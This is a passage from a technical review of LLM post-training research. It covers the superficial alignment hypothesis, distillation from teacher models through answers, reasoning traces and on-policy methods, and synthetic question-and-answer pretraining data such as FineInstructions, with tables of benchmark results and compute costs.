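Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes had almost stopped falling after 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500. They conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

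This is a good objection to the claim that 1,000 general examples are enough, but it is less clear that the additional examples taught the models anything new. Trillions of tokens of pretraining text include a lot of arithmetic, so a few thousand worked problems may mostly train a model to go step by step every time. Either way, it makes sense for developers to train a model on mathematics if people will use it for mathematics. But the theoretical dispute can't be settled without definitions of "knowledge" and "capability".

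*LIMA* didn't define "superficial". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that studies of this kind show only that superficial methods work to some degree. It defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from retraining only its output layer, the final step, which turns internal activations into token probabilities. By that definition, learning to solve GSM8K math problems is not superficial.

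### Measuring the distance in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a more general measure, the amount of information that somebody has to add to a model to make it do a task well. A task $T$ consists of a distribution $p$ of inputs $x$ and a scoring function $S$. The complexity of reaching a score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is

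$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\big\{\operatorname{len}(P) \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[S(x, P(x,\theta))\big] \ge \delta\big\}$$

Here $P$ is a program that can use the model's weights, and $\operatorname{len}(P)$ is its length in bits, not counting the weights. So $C$ is the length of the shortest such program that scores at least $\delta$ on average. The superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one, if it can use a pretrained model.

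No procedure can always find the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper bound on the complexity. For example, if a 5,000-bit program scores 70 percent, the complexity at 70 percent is at most 5,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for three kinds of short Python programs and did not count the code of standard libraries toward their length.

- **Prompts.** The program stores a compressed prompt with a few examples, unpacks it and puts it in front of every question. The weights stay as they are.
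- **Compressed training data.** The program stores training examples, unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers with the fine-tuned model.
- **Adapters.** The program stores a small set of additional weights, already trained, and attaches them to the model. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the smallest adapter of the usual type has 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits each, that takes 16 kilobytes, compared with 34 megabytes for the whole matrix.

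Prompts and training data take little space to store because the model is used to compress them. The compressed size of a text in bits is about the sum of the model's next-token losses over the text, using base-2 logarithms, so a token that the model gives probability 0.5 takes 1 bit. Better next-token prediction therefore shortens these programs directly, even if the model gets no better at the task.

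The main experiments used SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, all taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Without adaptation, they solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems. With a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph), Olmo3-32B solved 72.2 percent. The shortest programs on the curves were mostly prompts, and the script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits (463 bytes) by itself. If this program was a prompt, its compressed examples took up only 82 bytes. For translation from English to French, 499 bytes raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU.

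The largest model, Olmo3-32B, reached 78.4 percent on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, the size of one photograph. Even the longest programs hardly improved on that score.

They then ran the same search on Olmo3-7B at different points in its training. IFEval, the other benchmark in the table, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas.

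| | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best score reached from random weights | 1.1% | 26.6% |
| Best score reached after pretraining | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Program needed for that best score | 625 kB | 3.1 MB |
| Size beyond which programs hardly help after post-training | 1.25 kB | 1.25 kB |

Pretraining made the good scores possible, and post-training then made them reachable with programs hundreds or thousands of times shorter. (The 26.6 percent from random weights probably reflects how easy some rules are to obey by accident, since nonsense without commas also uses no commas.)

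The random-weights row shows what matched training achieves without pretraining, which is close to the comparison that the InstructGPT experiment lacked. Matched training alone achieved almost nothing on mathematics. But the team had only 395,000 mathematics examples and used learning rates suited to fine-tuning, so the result is little evidence of what matched training could achieve at the scale of pretraining.

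For the pretrained SmolLM3, performance on GSM8K levelled off only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of a full copy of the model's weights. Getting its best score required retraining the whole model and storing the result, which is hard to call superficial. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on IFEval. This looks like added ability. However, the method only gives upper bounds on program length, which can show that an ability was close at hand but not that it was absent. There may be a short program, not yet found, that gets 82.8 percent out of the pretrained model.

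Other features of the comparison probably exaggerate what post-training does. Both models' post-training mix included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, two of the tasks they were tested on. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the effect, and they added two tasks to check: translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models also went through midtraining between the pretrained and post-trained checkpoints (150 billion tokens for Olmo 3), and post-training included RL, which may itself add abilities.

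Program length also leaves out the effort of finding the program. The 625-kilobyte figure doesn't include the experiments behind it. Olmo 3's post-training used far more data, about 180 gigabytes of text, but it lets a user type an ordinary question about any of thousands of tasks. The short program serves one task, and someone has to know that task in advance and build the program. On this account, matched training is valuable mostly because it spares users that work.

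Vergara-Browne and colleagues also answer the earlier critics. They argue that scores that keep rising with more examples don't contradict their version of the hypothesis, because a higher target score may simply require more information. They found that retraining only the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, so its failure on GSM8K doesn't show that the task needs deep changes. Both replies are fair. But the new definition deliberately sets no limit on how short a program must be, or how high it must score, to count as superficial, so hardly any result could refute the hypothesis. The definition is still useful for measuring how far a base model is from a target score.

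### Changing how a question is read

Even a short training program might still change a lot inside the model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) compared what models represent internally with what they answer. Laubrock asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. He also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read the correct answer from the network's internal activations.

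He scored both with a sensitivity measure called $d'$, which depends on how often a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text. It is 0 when this happens half the time, 1 when it happens 76 percent of the time, and negative when it happens less than half the time. The probes did well, with median values from 1.35 on short chat messages to 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near zero, and often below it. Post-training lowered their $d'$ by 0.34 on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The effect varied a lot, and only 8 of 18 combinations of model and text type got worse under all three wordings of the question that he tried.

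Post-training helped on another task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. The base model Apertus 1.5 8B tended to rate false statements as truer than true ones ($d' = -0.88$), but after supervised fine-tuning it reached 4.54, the highest value the test allows. OLMo 2 7B rose from 0.80 to 3.36. Probes scored 4.54 on both models before and after fine-tuning. The base models therefore already contained the information, and fine-tuning got them to use it in their answers, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis.

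If fine-tuning changed only the format of the output, though, the difference between the base and fine-tuned versions should come from the last layers. Laubrock tested this by joining the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of the other. On the textbook summaries, base Apertus scored 0.43 on authorship and its fine-tuned version scored −0.04. A model with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base version and the rest from the fine-tuned one scored 0.59, and the reverse combination scored −0.50, so the early layers determined the outcome. For negated statements, layers 9 to 16 mattered most.

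He then copied internal activations from one version to the other at selected places in the prompt. From the middle of the network onward, copying the activations for the question and answer cue after the text carried over most or all of the change in the authorship answers, while copying those for the text itself had no effect. Fine-tuning had changed how the model uses the text to answer the question. In one case, negated statements in OLMo 2, it had also changed how the model represents the text itself. Copying the activations of the statement alone at layer 12 transferred 82 percent of the improvement to the base model.

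The evidence on location is weaker than the evidence on answers. It comes from two models for authorship and four for negation, and other researchers can't repeat the authorship part because its texts are private. Some of the joined models scored outside the range of their two parents, as the −0.50 above shows. The method therefore identifies which weights account for the difference, but not where the model computes it. Laubrock counts his results as partial support for the hypothesis. The small programs of Vergara-Browne and colleagues are compatible with these results, because a small amount of information can change early layers as well as late ones.

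He also tested what determines whether fine-tuning helps or harms. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false. He searched it for requests to judge whether an AI had written a text and found none. So he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments about news articles, labeled either correctly or at random.

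| Test texts | $d'$ with random labels | $d'$ with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 |

About 2,000 correct examples were enough to make the model use information it already had, even on textbook summaries, which it had not practised on. But the same examples made it worse at chat messages, because the features that mark AI-written news can mark human-written chat. A probe trained only on news, using the base model's activations, also ranked the chats in the wrong order, and the fine-tuned model's answers correlated with the probe's output (rank correlation 0.68). A small amount of matched training can therefore help or hurt a lot, and a developer has to match the kinds of text people will bring as well as the question they will ask.

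## Imitating a capable author: copied answers and copied reasoning

In the invented forum, a model helped the asker far more often when it continued as an expert than when it continued as any likely poster. A developer can go further by training a model mainly on text from a capable author, usually a stronger model because it can write a million answers on request. Training one model (the student) on the outputs or probabilities of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

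### Predicting an author and writing like one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that reads the product and predicts the primes has to factor it. Similarly, predicting someone's slip of the tongue takes a good knowledge of the speaker, though making one takes no skill. Yudkowsky uses this to argue against the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. The argument works, but it concerns what the loss would reward in a perfect predictor. A real network will probably never learn to factor large numbers from such lines, so its loss on them will stay high while its predictions of easier text improve.

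In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make a total of 18,530 guesses at the next token of web text. The people were right 29 percent of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56 percent. Every participant did worse than GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, and the seven who made more than 500 guesses did no better than average. Unfamiliar tokens may explain some of this, since the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. Yet people write more coherently than small models do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and so spends capacity on features that make no difference to coherence. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the models may owe their lead to storing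 more general knowledge than a person can, and that good predictors may still plan poorly.

Both arguments are reasons to think that next-token training uses model capacity on detail no user needs. Someone who wants a bread recipe doesn't need the model to predict which brand of flour a particular blogger would mention. But the same training rewards knowing how long dough takes to rise, because that helps predict the blogger's next sentence. Nobody in this dispute has measured how much capacity goes to each kind of detail, so the waste could be large or small.

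Imitating one capable author should reduce the waste, since the student has one style to learn instead of thousands. But this is still next-token prediction, so the loss depends on the author's phrasing as well as the substance.

### Copied answers

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much a student model gains from a teacher's finished answers. They collected ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, computing the loss only on the responses. The models initially looked strong, with crowd workers rating about 70 percent of their outputs as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

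The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers. They also trained versions of the models on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the same style.

| Imitation data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

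ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad mix made the models worse, and adding more of it didn't help, but training on the narrow set closed much of the gap. The students learned mostly style from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used one 13 percent of the time, the most heavily trained student 81 percent, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83 percent. In one example, the student explained a machine learning technique with an overview, a list and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

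Style may also explain some of the drop in the table. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference, so a chatty model will often be marked wrong, and the narrow set taught the models to answer in a few words. But the students trained on conversations also didn't improve on a coding test or on MMLU, where they only had to pick an option.

Gudibande and colleagues think that the base models lacked the knowledge and that imitation data a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data can't supply it. They also warn that training a student model to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to guess. They recommend building better base models.

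### Copied reasoning

A finished answer leaves out the work that produced it. Suppose a teacher answers "408" when asked for 17 × 24. To give 408 a high probability, the student has to do the whole multiplication with the fixed amount of computation available before it writes the answer. If it can't, it will learn to write plausible three-digit numbers. If the teacher first writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the two add up to 408, each part is easy to predict from the parts before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite research arguing that models trained on next-token prediction can learn some otherwise unlearnable multi-step tasks if the text spells out every step.

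By early 2025 several developers had released models that show a long chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and others could train on these traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contains the best-known comparison between training on such traces and running RL directly. DeepSeek had trained its R1 model largely by RL with checkable rewards, in which outputs are checked by a program or against a known answer. It then fine-tuned smaller open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It also ran RL directly on one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, for more than 10,000 steps.

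| Test (% correct) | RL on the base model | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

RL can do better than the RL column shows. *DAPO* (2025) reached 50 percent on AIME 2024 from the same base model in half as many steps, while a plain version of the algorithm reached only 30, so the result depends heavily on the training recipe. Even 50 percent is more than 22 points below the distilled model. But DeepSeek did not match the compute of its RL and distillation runs, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1.

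Far fewer traces can also produce a large gain. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini model write a trace and an answer for each. They kept 1,000, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them for 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model went from solving 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems to solving 15. It solved 17 when the researchers stopped it from finishing early and appended "Wait" to its reasoning. A model trained on all 59,000 examples solved 16 but took 56 times as many GPU-hours to train, and one trained on 1,000 examples picked at random solved 11. With so few problems, only the larger differences mean much. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the traces only activated this ability, much as LIMA's examples were supposed to do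 for chat.

Smaller models seem to need much more data. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, improved a dataset over several versions and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each. On AIME 2025, the original instruction-tuned model scored 8.0 percent. Fine-tuning raised this to 12.7 with 17,000 examples, 25.3 with 114,000, 38.7 with a million and 53.3 with 1.2 million. DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size scored 38.0. The last gain came from a different teacher and a better recipe, found through more than 1,000 experiments; the small increase in data can hardly explain it. The best teacher in these experiments was QwQ-32B, which scores lower than R1 on the target tests, so the most capable author isn't always the best one to imitate.

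Whether the training answers were correct mattered surprisingly little. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of the s1 answers to be right, and Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers without a significant gain. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) likewise trained on R1's unfiltered responses to 920 old AIME problems, although about 15 percent of the responses were wrong. The student models were apparently learning how to work through a problem, which a reasoning trace can show even when its final answer is wrong.

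*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested the effect of reasoning more directly, by removing it from records of a teacher carrying out tasks on websites and keeping everything else. Students trained on the full records completed 41.5 percent of test tasks, and students trained on the actions alone still completed 33.6 percent. Cutting each piece of reasoning off at 250 characters was worse than removing it, at 26.8 percent, perhaps because the students learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

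Reasoning traces probably explain only part of why imitation worked so much better in 2025 than in 2023. The base models were also stronger, and the tests had moved from recalling facts, which a trace can't supply, to mathematics and code. Student models that reason at length also do more computing for every answer. On one set of contest problems, R1 solved 61.8 percent with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason this way, solved 24.7 percent with 711 tokens in total. Users pay for the extra tokens on every request, a cost that training budgets don't include.

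The gains are also mostly limited to tasks like those in the traces, as they were with the narrow set of factual questions. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter models distilled by the OpenThoughts team and by DeepSeek averaged 0.6 and 0.5 percent on agent tests. A model of the same size trained for software work scored only 3.0 percent, so the tests were very hard for models this small.

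### Scoring the student's own text

A student that copies traces still gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write an attempt, after which the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token at that point.

| Method | Source of the text | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | Teacher | The token the teacher wrote at each position |
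| RL | Student | One score for the whole attempt |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probabilities at each position |

*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows how the first row relates to the last. Classic distillation compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, using text the teacher wrote. Keeping only the token the teacher wrote, and dropping a term that doesn't depend on the student, gives the ordinary next-token loss.

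The usual loss for on-policy distillation is

$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\left[\sum_t\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid c,o_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid c,o_{<t})}{\pi_T(v\mid c,o_{<t})}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher, $o_{<t}$ what the student has written so far and $v$ a possible next token. If there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty at that position is $0.8\log 8+0.2\log(0.2/0.9)$, or about 1.36. The penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The loss contains no reward and can be computed without a known answer.

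Early reports describe very large savings. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the developers of the Qwen3 models found that the method took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of RL and gave better results. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports 1,800 GPU-hours instead of 17,920 for a score of 70 percent on AIME 2024, which may well be the same measurement. BestHub's *How On-Policy Distillation Cuts LLM Training Cost by 90%* gives a ninefold saving over ordinary imitation if the teacher's texts already exist, and up to thirtyfold if the work of generating them is counted.

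Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, measured compute in operations instead of hours or training steps. GRPO is a common form of RL that scores several attempts at the same problem against their average. For a student with $N_s$ parameters, it takes about $10N_s$ operations per generated token: $2N_s$ to write the token, $2N_s$ to recompute its probability and $6N_s$ to update the model. On-policy distillation adds $2N_t$ for a teacher with $N_t$ parameters. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, on-policy distillation takes about 104 billion operations per token, compared with 40 billion for GRPO.

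Under matched settings, RL generally reached higher accuracy than distillation from a separately trained teacher for the same number of operations. On the programming test, RL reached 46.4 percent after $0.6\times10^{18}$ operations, while distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 28.7 percent after $68.7\times10^{18}$. RL even did better on practice problems that the student had failed in all 32 attempts and the teacher usually solved, where RL should have had almost nothing to learn from. Distilled students also tended to write increasingly long responses, which further increased the number of operations. Distillation did better only in mathematics, and only when training sampled one attempt per problem instead of eight.

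These results come from students with at most 8 billion parameters and the simplest version of the loss. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) found the opposite effect on length with its own teacher-based method. Its student learned the teacher's more concise reasoning, and each training step soon took less time than with RL. Still, Liu and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that feedback on every token doesn't by itself make a method computationally efficient.

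The results depended on the choice of teacher. When a 4-billion-parameter student learned from a copy of itself that had already been trained with RL, it matched the copy's 33.9 percent on contest mathematics with a fiftieth of the operations that RL had needed. Students generally came closer to their teachers when the two models' most likely next tokens overlapped more at the start, though this evidence covers only one student model. A capable author may be hard to imitate simply because it writes so differently from the student.

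### Who paid for the teacher

The fiftyfold saving is for the distillation step alone. RL used $10.1\times10^{18}$ operations to make the teacher, and distillation used another $0.2\times10^{18}$ to produce a student of about the same accuracy. A developer who wanted only a model for mathematics would have done better to stop after RL and use the teacher.

Distillation saves computation overall when there are several teachers to combine. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of the student on mathematics and another on code, using $10.7\times10^{18}$ operations in total. Distilling both into a single model added 5.2 percent to that total. Including the teachers' training, this took 42 percent fewer operations than RL on both subjects at once needed to reach the same accuracy. With four subjects, the saving was 31.6 percent.

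Large developers now work in much the same way. The newsletter Interconnects describes how Nvidia distilled more than ten specialist teachers into its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft did three separate RL runs and trained a single model on their reasoning traces. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it used no other company's models as teachers and that the model scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025. In both cases, the developer paid for the teachers as well as the student.

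A student model's training compute can be misleading when another organization built the teacher. Training s1 took 7 GPU-hours, but that excludes developing Gemini and generating the traces for all 59,029 questions, most of which the team discarded. *DeepSeek-R1* gives more detail about its teacher's compute. RL and related training for R1 and its predecessor took 142,000 GPU-hours, and creating fine-tuning data took another 5,000. Neither figure includes pretraining the base model.

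Let $T$ be the cost of building a teacher, $D$ the cost of having it generate the data, $S$ the cost of training one student on that data and $R$ the cost of getting one student equally far by RL. For $n$ students, imitation is cheaper overall if

$$T+D+nS<nR,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad n>\frac{T+D}{R-S}$$

DeepSeek doesn't report $R$ or $S$ for its distilled models. With a hypothetical saving of 20,000 GPU-hours per student, it would take eight students to make up for the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher would have existed anyway, $T$ drops out and even the first student saves compute. R1 was a product in its own right, so DeepSeek could reasonably treat its distilled models as taking little compute. But a comparison of imitation and RL as ways to create a new ability has to include $T$.

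A student trained by imitation also tends to stop improving near its teacher's level. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8 percent and its best student 72.6, while the Gemini model that s1 learned from scored 60.0 and s1 scored 56.7. Liu and colleagues report an exception they can't explain, in which a student reached 51 percent after learning from a teacher that scored 40, but that teacher was an RL-trained copy of the student. DeepSeek's developers conclude that going further may still require stronger base models and more RL. They built R1 by applying RL to a strong base model, and every student in these comparisons had also been pretrained on ordinary text before imitation training.

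## FineInstructions: rewriting web documents as questions and answers before pretraining

A developer can also match training to deployed use by changing the text used in pretraining. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) converted web documents into more than a billion instructions with answers, and pretrained models from scratch on these alone. The models still learned by predicting tokens, but in text that looks like an assistant answering a user.

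Microsoft researchers had given a reason to expect this to help. They pretrained the model Phi-4 largely on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, and argued in their 2024 report that such text is closer to the contexts in which people use the finished model. A model that has seen a fact only in forum posts may give it a low probability in a chat, because chats look very different from forums.

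### One page through the pipeline

Patel and colleagues began with 21.5 million requests that people had written to chatbots, search engines and forums. They removed harmful requests and any that overlapped with common benchmarks, which left about 18 million. A model with 1 billion parameters then turned each request into a template by replacing its specifics with labelled blanks, as in "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?" The model also described the kind of document that could fill in the blanks and supply an answer.

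One of the paper's sample documents comes from a mailing list for people with insulin pumps. A member called Spot writes that diabetes often comes with severe gum disease and a dry mouth, which lead to decay and lost teeth. Jill replies that she has no gum disease, flosses daily and does not intend to do it after every meal. An advertisement for Yahoo auctions and instructions for unsubscribing appear below her message.

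The pipeline matches pages like this with templates using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. It makes one list for the whole document and five for different stretches of it, so a long page can match templates on several topics. It then draws six templates at random from those above a similarity threshold, weighting the draw so that the mix of simple and complex requests resembles real conversations with chatbots.

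A 3-billion-parameter model then fills in the blanks and finds an answer, at least 80 percent of which must be text from the document. For the mailing-list page, the instruction became "what effects does diabetes have?" The model wrote the first six words of the answer, "Diabetes has several effects, including being", and copied the other two dozen from Spot's message, including the spelling mistakes. For long excerpts, the model writes only the first and last few words and a program copies in the rest, which saves a lot of computing.

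Finally, a 3.8-billion-parameter judge model scores each pair from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps those scoring at least 4. The pairs from a document can't contain more tokens in total than the document itself, which leaves about three pairs per document.

The finished question-and-answer pair leaves out the advertisement, the unsubscribing instructions and any mention of Jill. It also leaves out the fact that the claim was one list member's opinion. A model trained on the pair therefore learns to give the claim as the answer, instead of learning from the original page that people on mailing lists write such things.

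The instructions are varied, with no template accounting for more than 0.09 percent of them, but they resemble web searches more than requests to an assistant. About half come from templates based on a collection of search-engine questions and 27 percent from templates based on Reddit, compared with about 15 percent from the two main chatbot logs. Only 6.4 percent ask for a piece of work rather than information, whereas Chatterji and colleagues put that share at 40 percent for ChatGPT.

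### Results with equal token counts

Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on two collections of web text, and on rewritten versions with the same number of tokens. They made four passes over the smaller collection, which has about 23 billion tokens, and one pass over the larger, which has about 300 billion. Both collections came from earlier rewriting projects, so the team could also train models on those projects' own rewrites.

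In *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024), Cheng, Gu and colleagues generated 200 million instruction-response pairs and added them to raw text. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset contains rephrased documents, question-answer pairs, and condensed or extracted knowledge. Patel and colleagues tested the full Nemotron-CC mixture, the question-answer pairs alone, and rephrased documents alone, a method called WRAP.

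FineInstructions compares the models on three tests. MixEval has 4,000 questions from academic benchmarks, and GPT-5 mini checks the answers against reference answers. In MT-Bench-101, GPT-5 mini gives replies to more open-ended requests a score out of 10. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo chooses between two models' replies, with a correction for length. The last column shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the FineInstructions model to the model in that row.

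| Training text | MixEval (%) | MixEval-Hard (%) | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **23 billion tokens** | | | | |
| Web documents | 17.8 | 14.0 | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| FineInstructions | 31.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 | |
| **300 billion tokens** | | | | |
| Web documents | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents (WRAP) | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
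| Nemotron-CC questions and answers | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-CC mixture | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | |

The team repeated the comparison on the larger collection with smaller and larger models.

| Parameters | MixEval, web (%) | MixEval, FineInstructions (%) | MT-Bench-101, web | MT-Bench-101, FineInstructions | FineInstructions preferred |
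|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 18.5 | 31.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 65.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 24.0 | 33.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 63.6% |
| 7 billion | 33.0 | 42.6 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 59.0% |

The 1.8-billion-parameter FineInstructions model matched the 7-billion-parameter model trained on web text on MixEval and won exactly half of their AlpacaEval comparisons. If that held in practice, a developer could serve a model about a quarter of the size. But the advantage of FineInstructions on open-ended requests shrinks as models grow, and on MT-Bench-101 it disappears by 7 billion parameters.

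Comparing models at equal token counts also leaves out the computing needed to rewrite the documents. Assuming 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each token read, training the 1.8-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about $3.2\times10^{21}$ operations. Having a 3-billion-parameter model read the source documents once takes another $1.8\times10^{21}$, which is more than half of the training total. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the same reading adds about a seventh. Matching, writing and judging take more computing, but the data can be reused to train later models.

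### Knowledge, or practice at answering

Patel and colleagues conclude that their method makes models absorb knowledge more efficiently. The separate MixEval scores support this only in part.

| Source of questions | Number | Web, 23 billion | FineInstructions, 23 billion | Web, 300 billion | FineInstructions, 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 1,328 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 20.4 | 20.9 |
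| MMLU (exam questions) | 681 | 30.1 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| DROP (reading a passage) | 473 | 5.2 | 33.2 | 13.6 | 38.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 308 | 32.8 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 37.7 |

TriviaQA is the most direct test of stored facts. It makes up a third of MixEval, but on the larger collection it contributes almost nothing to the gain, while MMLU and DROP contribute about two thirds. The web model's 28.0 percent on MMLU is barely better than guessing among four options. The model may have stored more knowledge than this score shows but fail to choose an option, much as GPT-3 sometimes continued a question with multiple-choice answers. DROP supplies the passage needed to answer each question, so a model can score better on it without storing more knowledge.

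Model size and the amount of text also made surprisingly little difference to the FineInstructions models. The 300-million-parameter model scored 31.9 on MixEval, and one six times as large scored 33.0. If the gains came mainly from knowledge, the larger model should have had a larger lead. On the smaller collection, however, TriviaQA rose by 10 points. The Phi-4 argument may be right where text is limited, and matter less once a model has trained on enough text to use facts in formats it didn't learn them in.

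Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include the main practical comparison, a model pretrained on web text and then instruction-tuned, which is what developers normally build. The web models had to answer instructions without any instruction tuning, and LIMA showed that 1,000 examples can greatly improve how a model does this. Patel and colleagues reply to concerns about mismatched formats by pointing out that the rival synthetic methods also turn documents into queries and responses. That is a reasonable defence of the comparisons with those methods, but not of the comparison with ordinary pretraining. Even among the synthetic methods, the formats differ somewhat, because many of the rivals' questions make sense only beside the source document ("What club does Helen like?").

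Instruction tuning might reduce the lead but wouldn't necessarily remove it. Cheng and colleagues report that models pretrained on their mixture of raw text and instructions gained more from later instruction tuning than ordinarily pretrained models did.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, comes closest to the missing comparison. The researchers used 58,698 Wikipedia articles to build SYNTH, a synthetic dataset of questions, reasoning and answers, and trained a 600-million-parameter model on it with no later training stage. They also trained two identical models, one on Wikipedia itself and one on educational PDFs, then fine-tuned both on about 140,000 conversations and multiple-choice questions. The SYNTH model averaged 42.2 percent on multiple-choice tests, compared with 26.1 and 25.1 percent for the other two. On open questions it averaged 24.3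 percent, compared with 10.2 and 13.5 percent.

This is some evidence that matched pretraining can beat ordinary pretraining followed by tuning, but the tuning was light. It added about 0.2 percent to the models' compute and included no reasoning, and both models still scored at chance on MMLU after practising nearly 40,000 questions in its format. SYNTH also includes multiple-choice practice. The SYNTH model took 2,379 GPU-hours, including its share of generating the data, compared with roughly 1,000 for each of the others. That total excludes 81,264 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

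### Format, clutter or a larger model's help

Rewriting a page as questions and answers, as FineInstructions does, changes its format, removes clutter and brings in the work of other models all at once. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) varied these factors more carefully in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half of them original web text and half rewritten by a 1-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks, with three worked examples in each prompt.

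| What the second half contained | Average score |
|---|---|
| More of the original web text | 11.82 |
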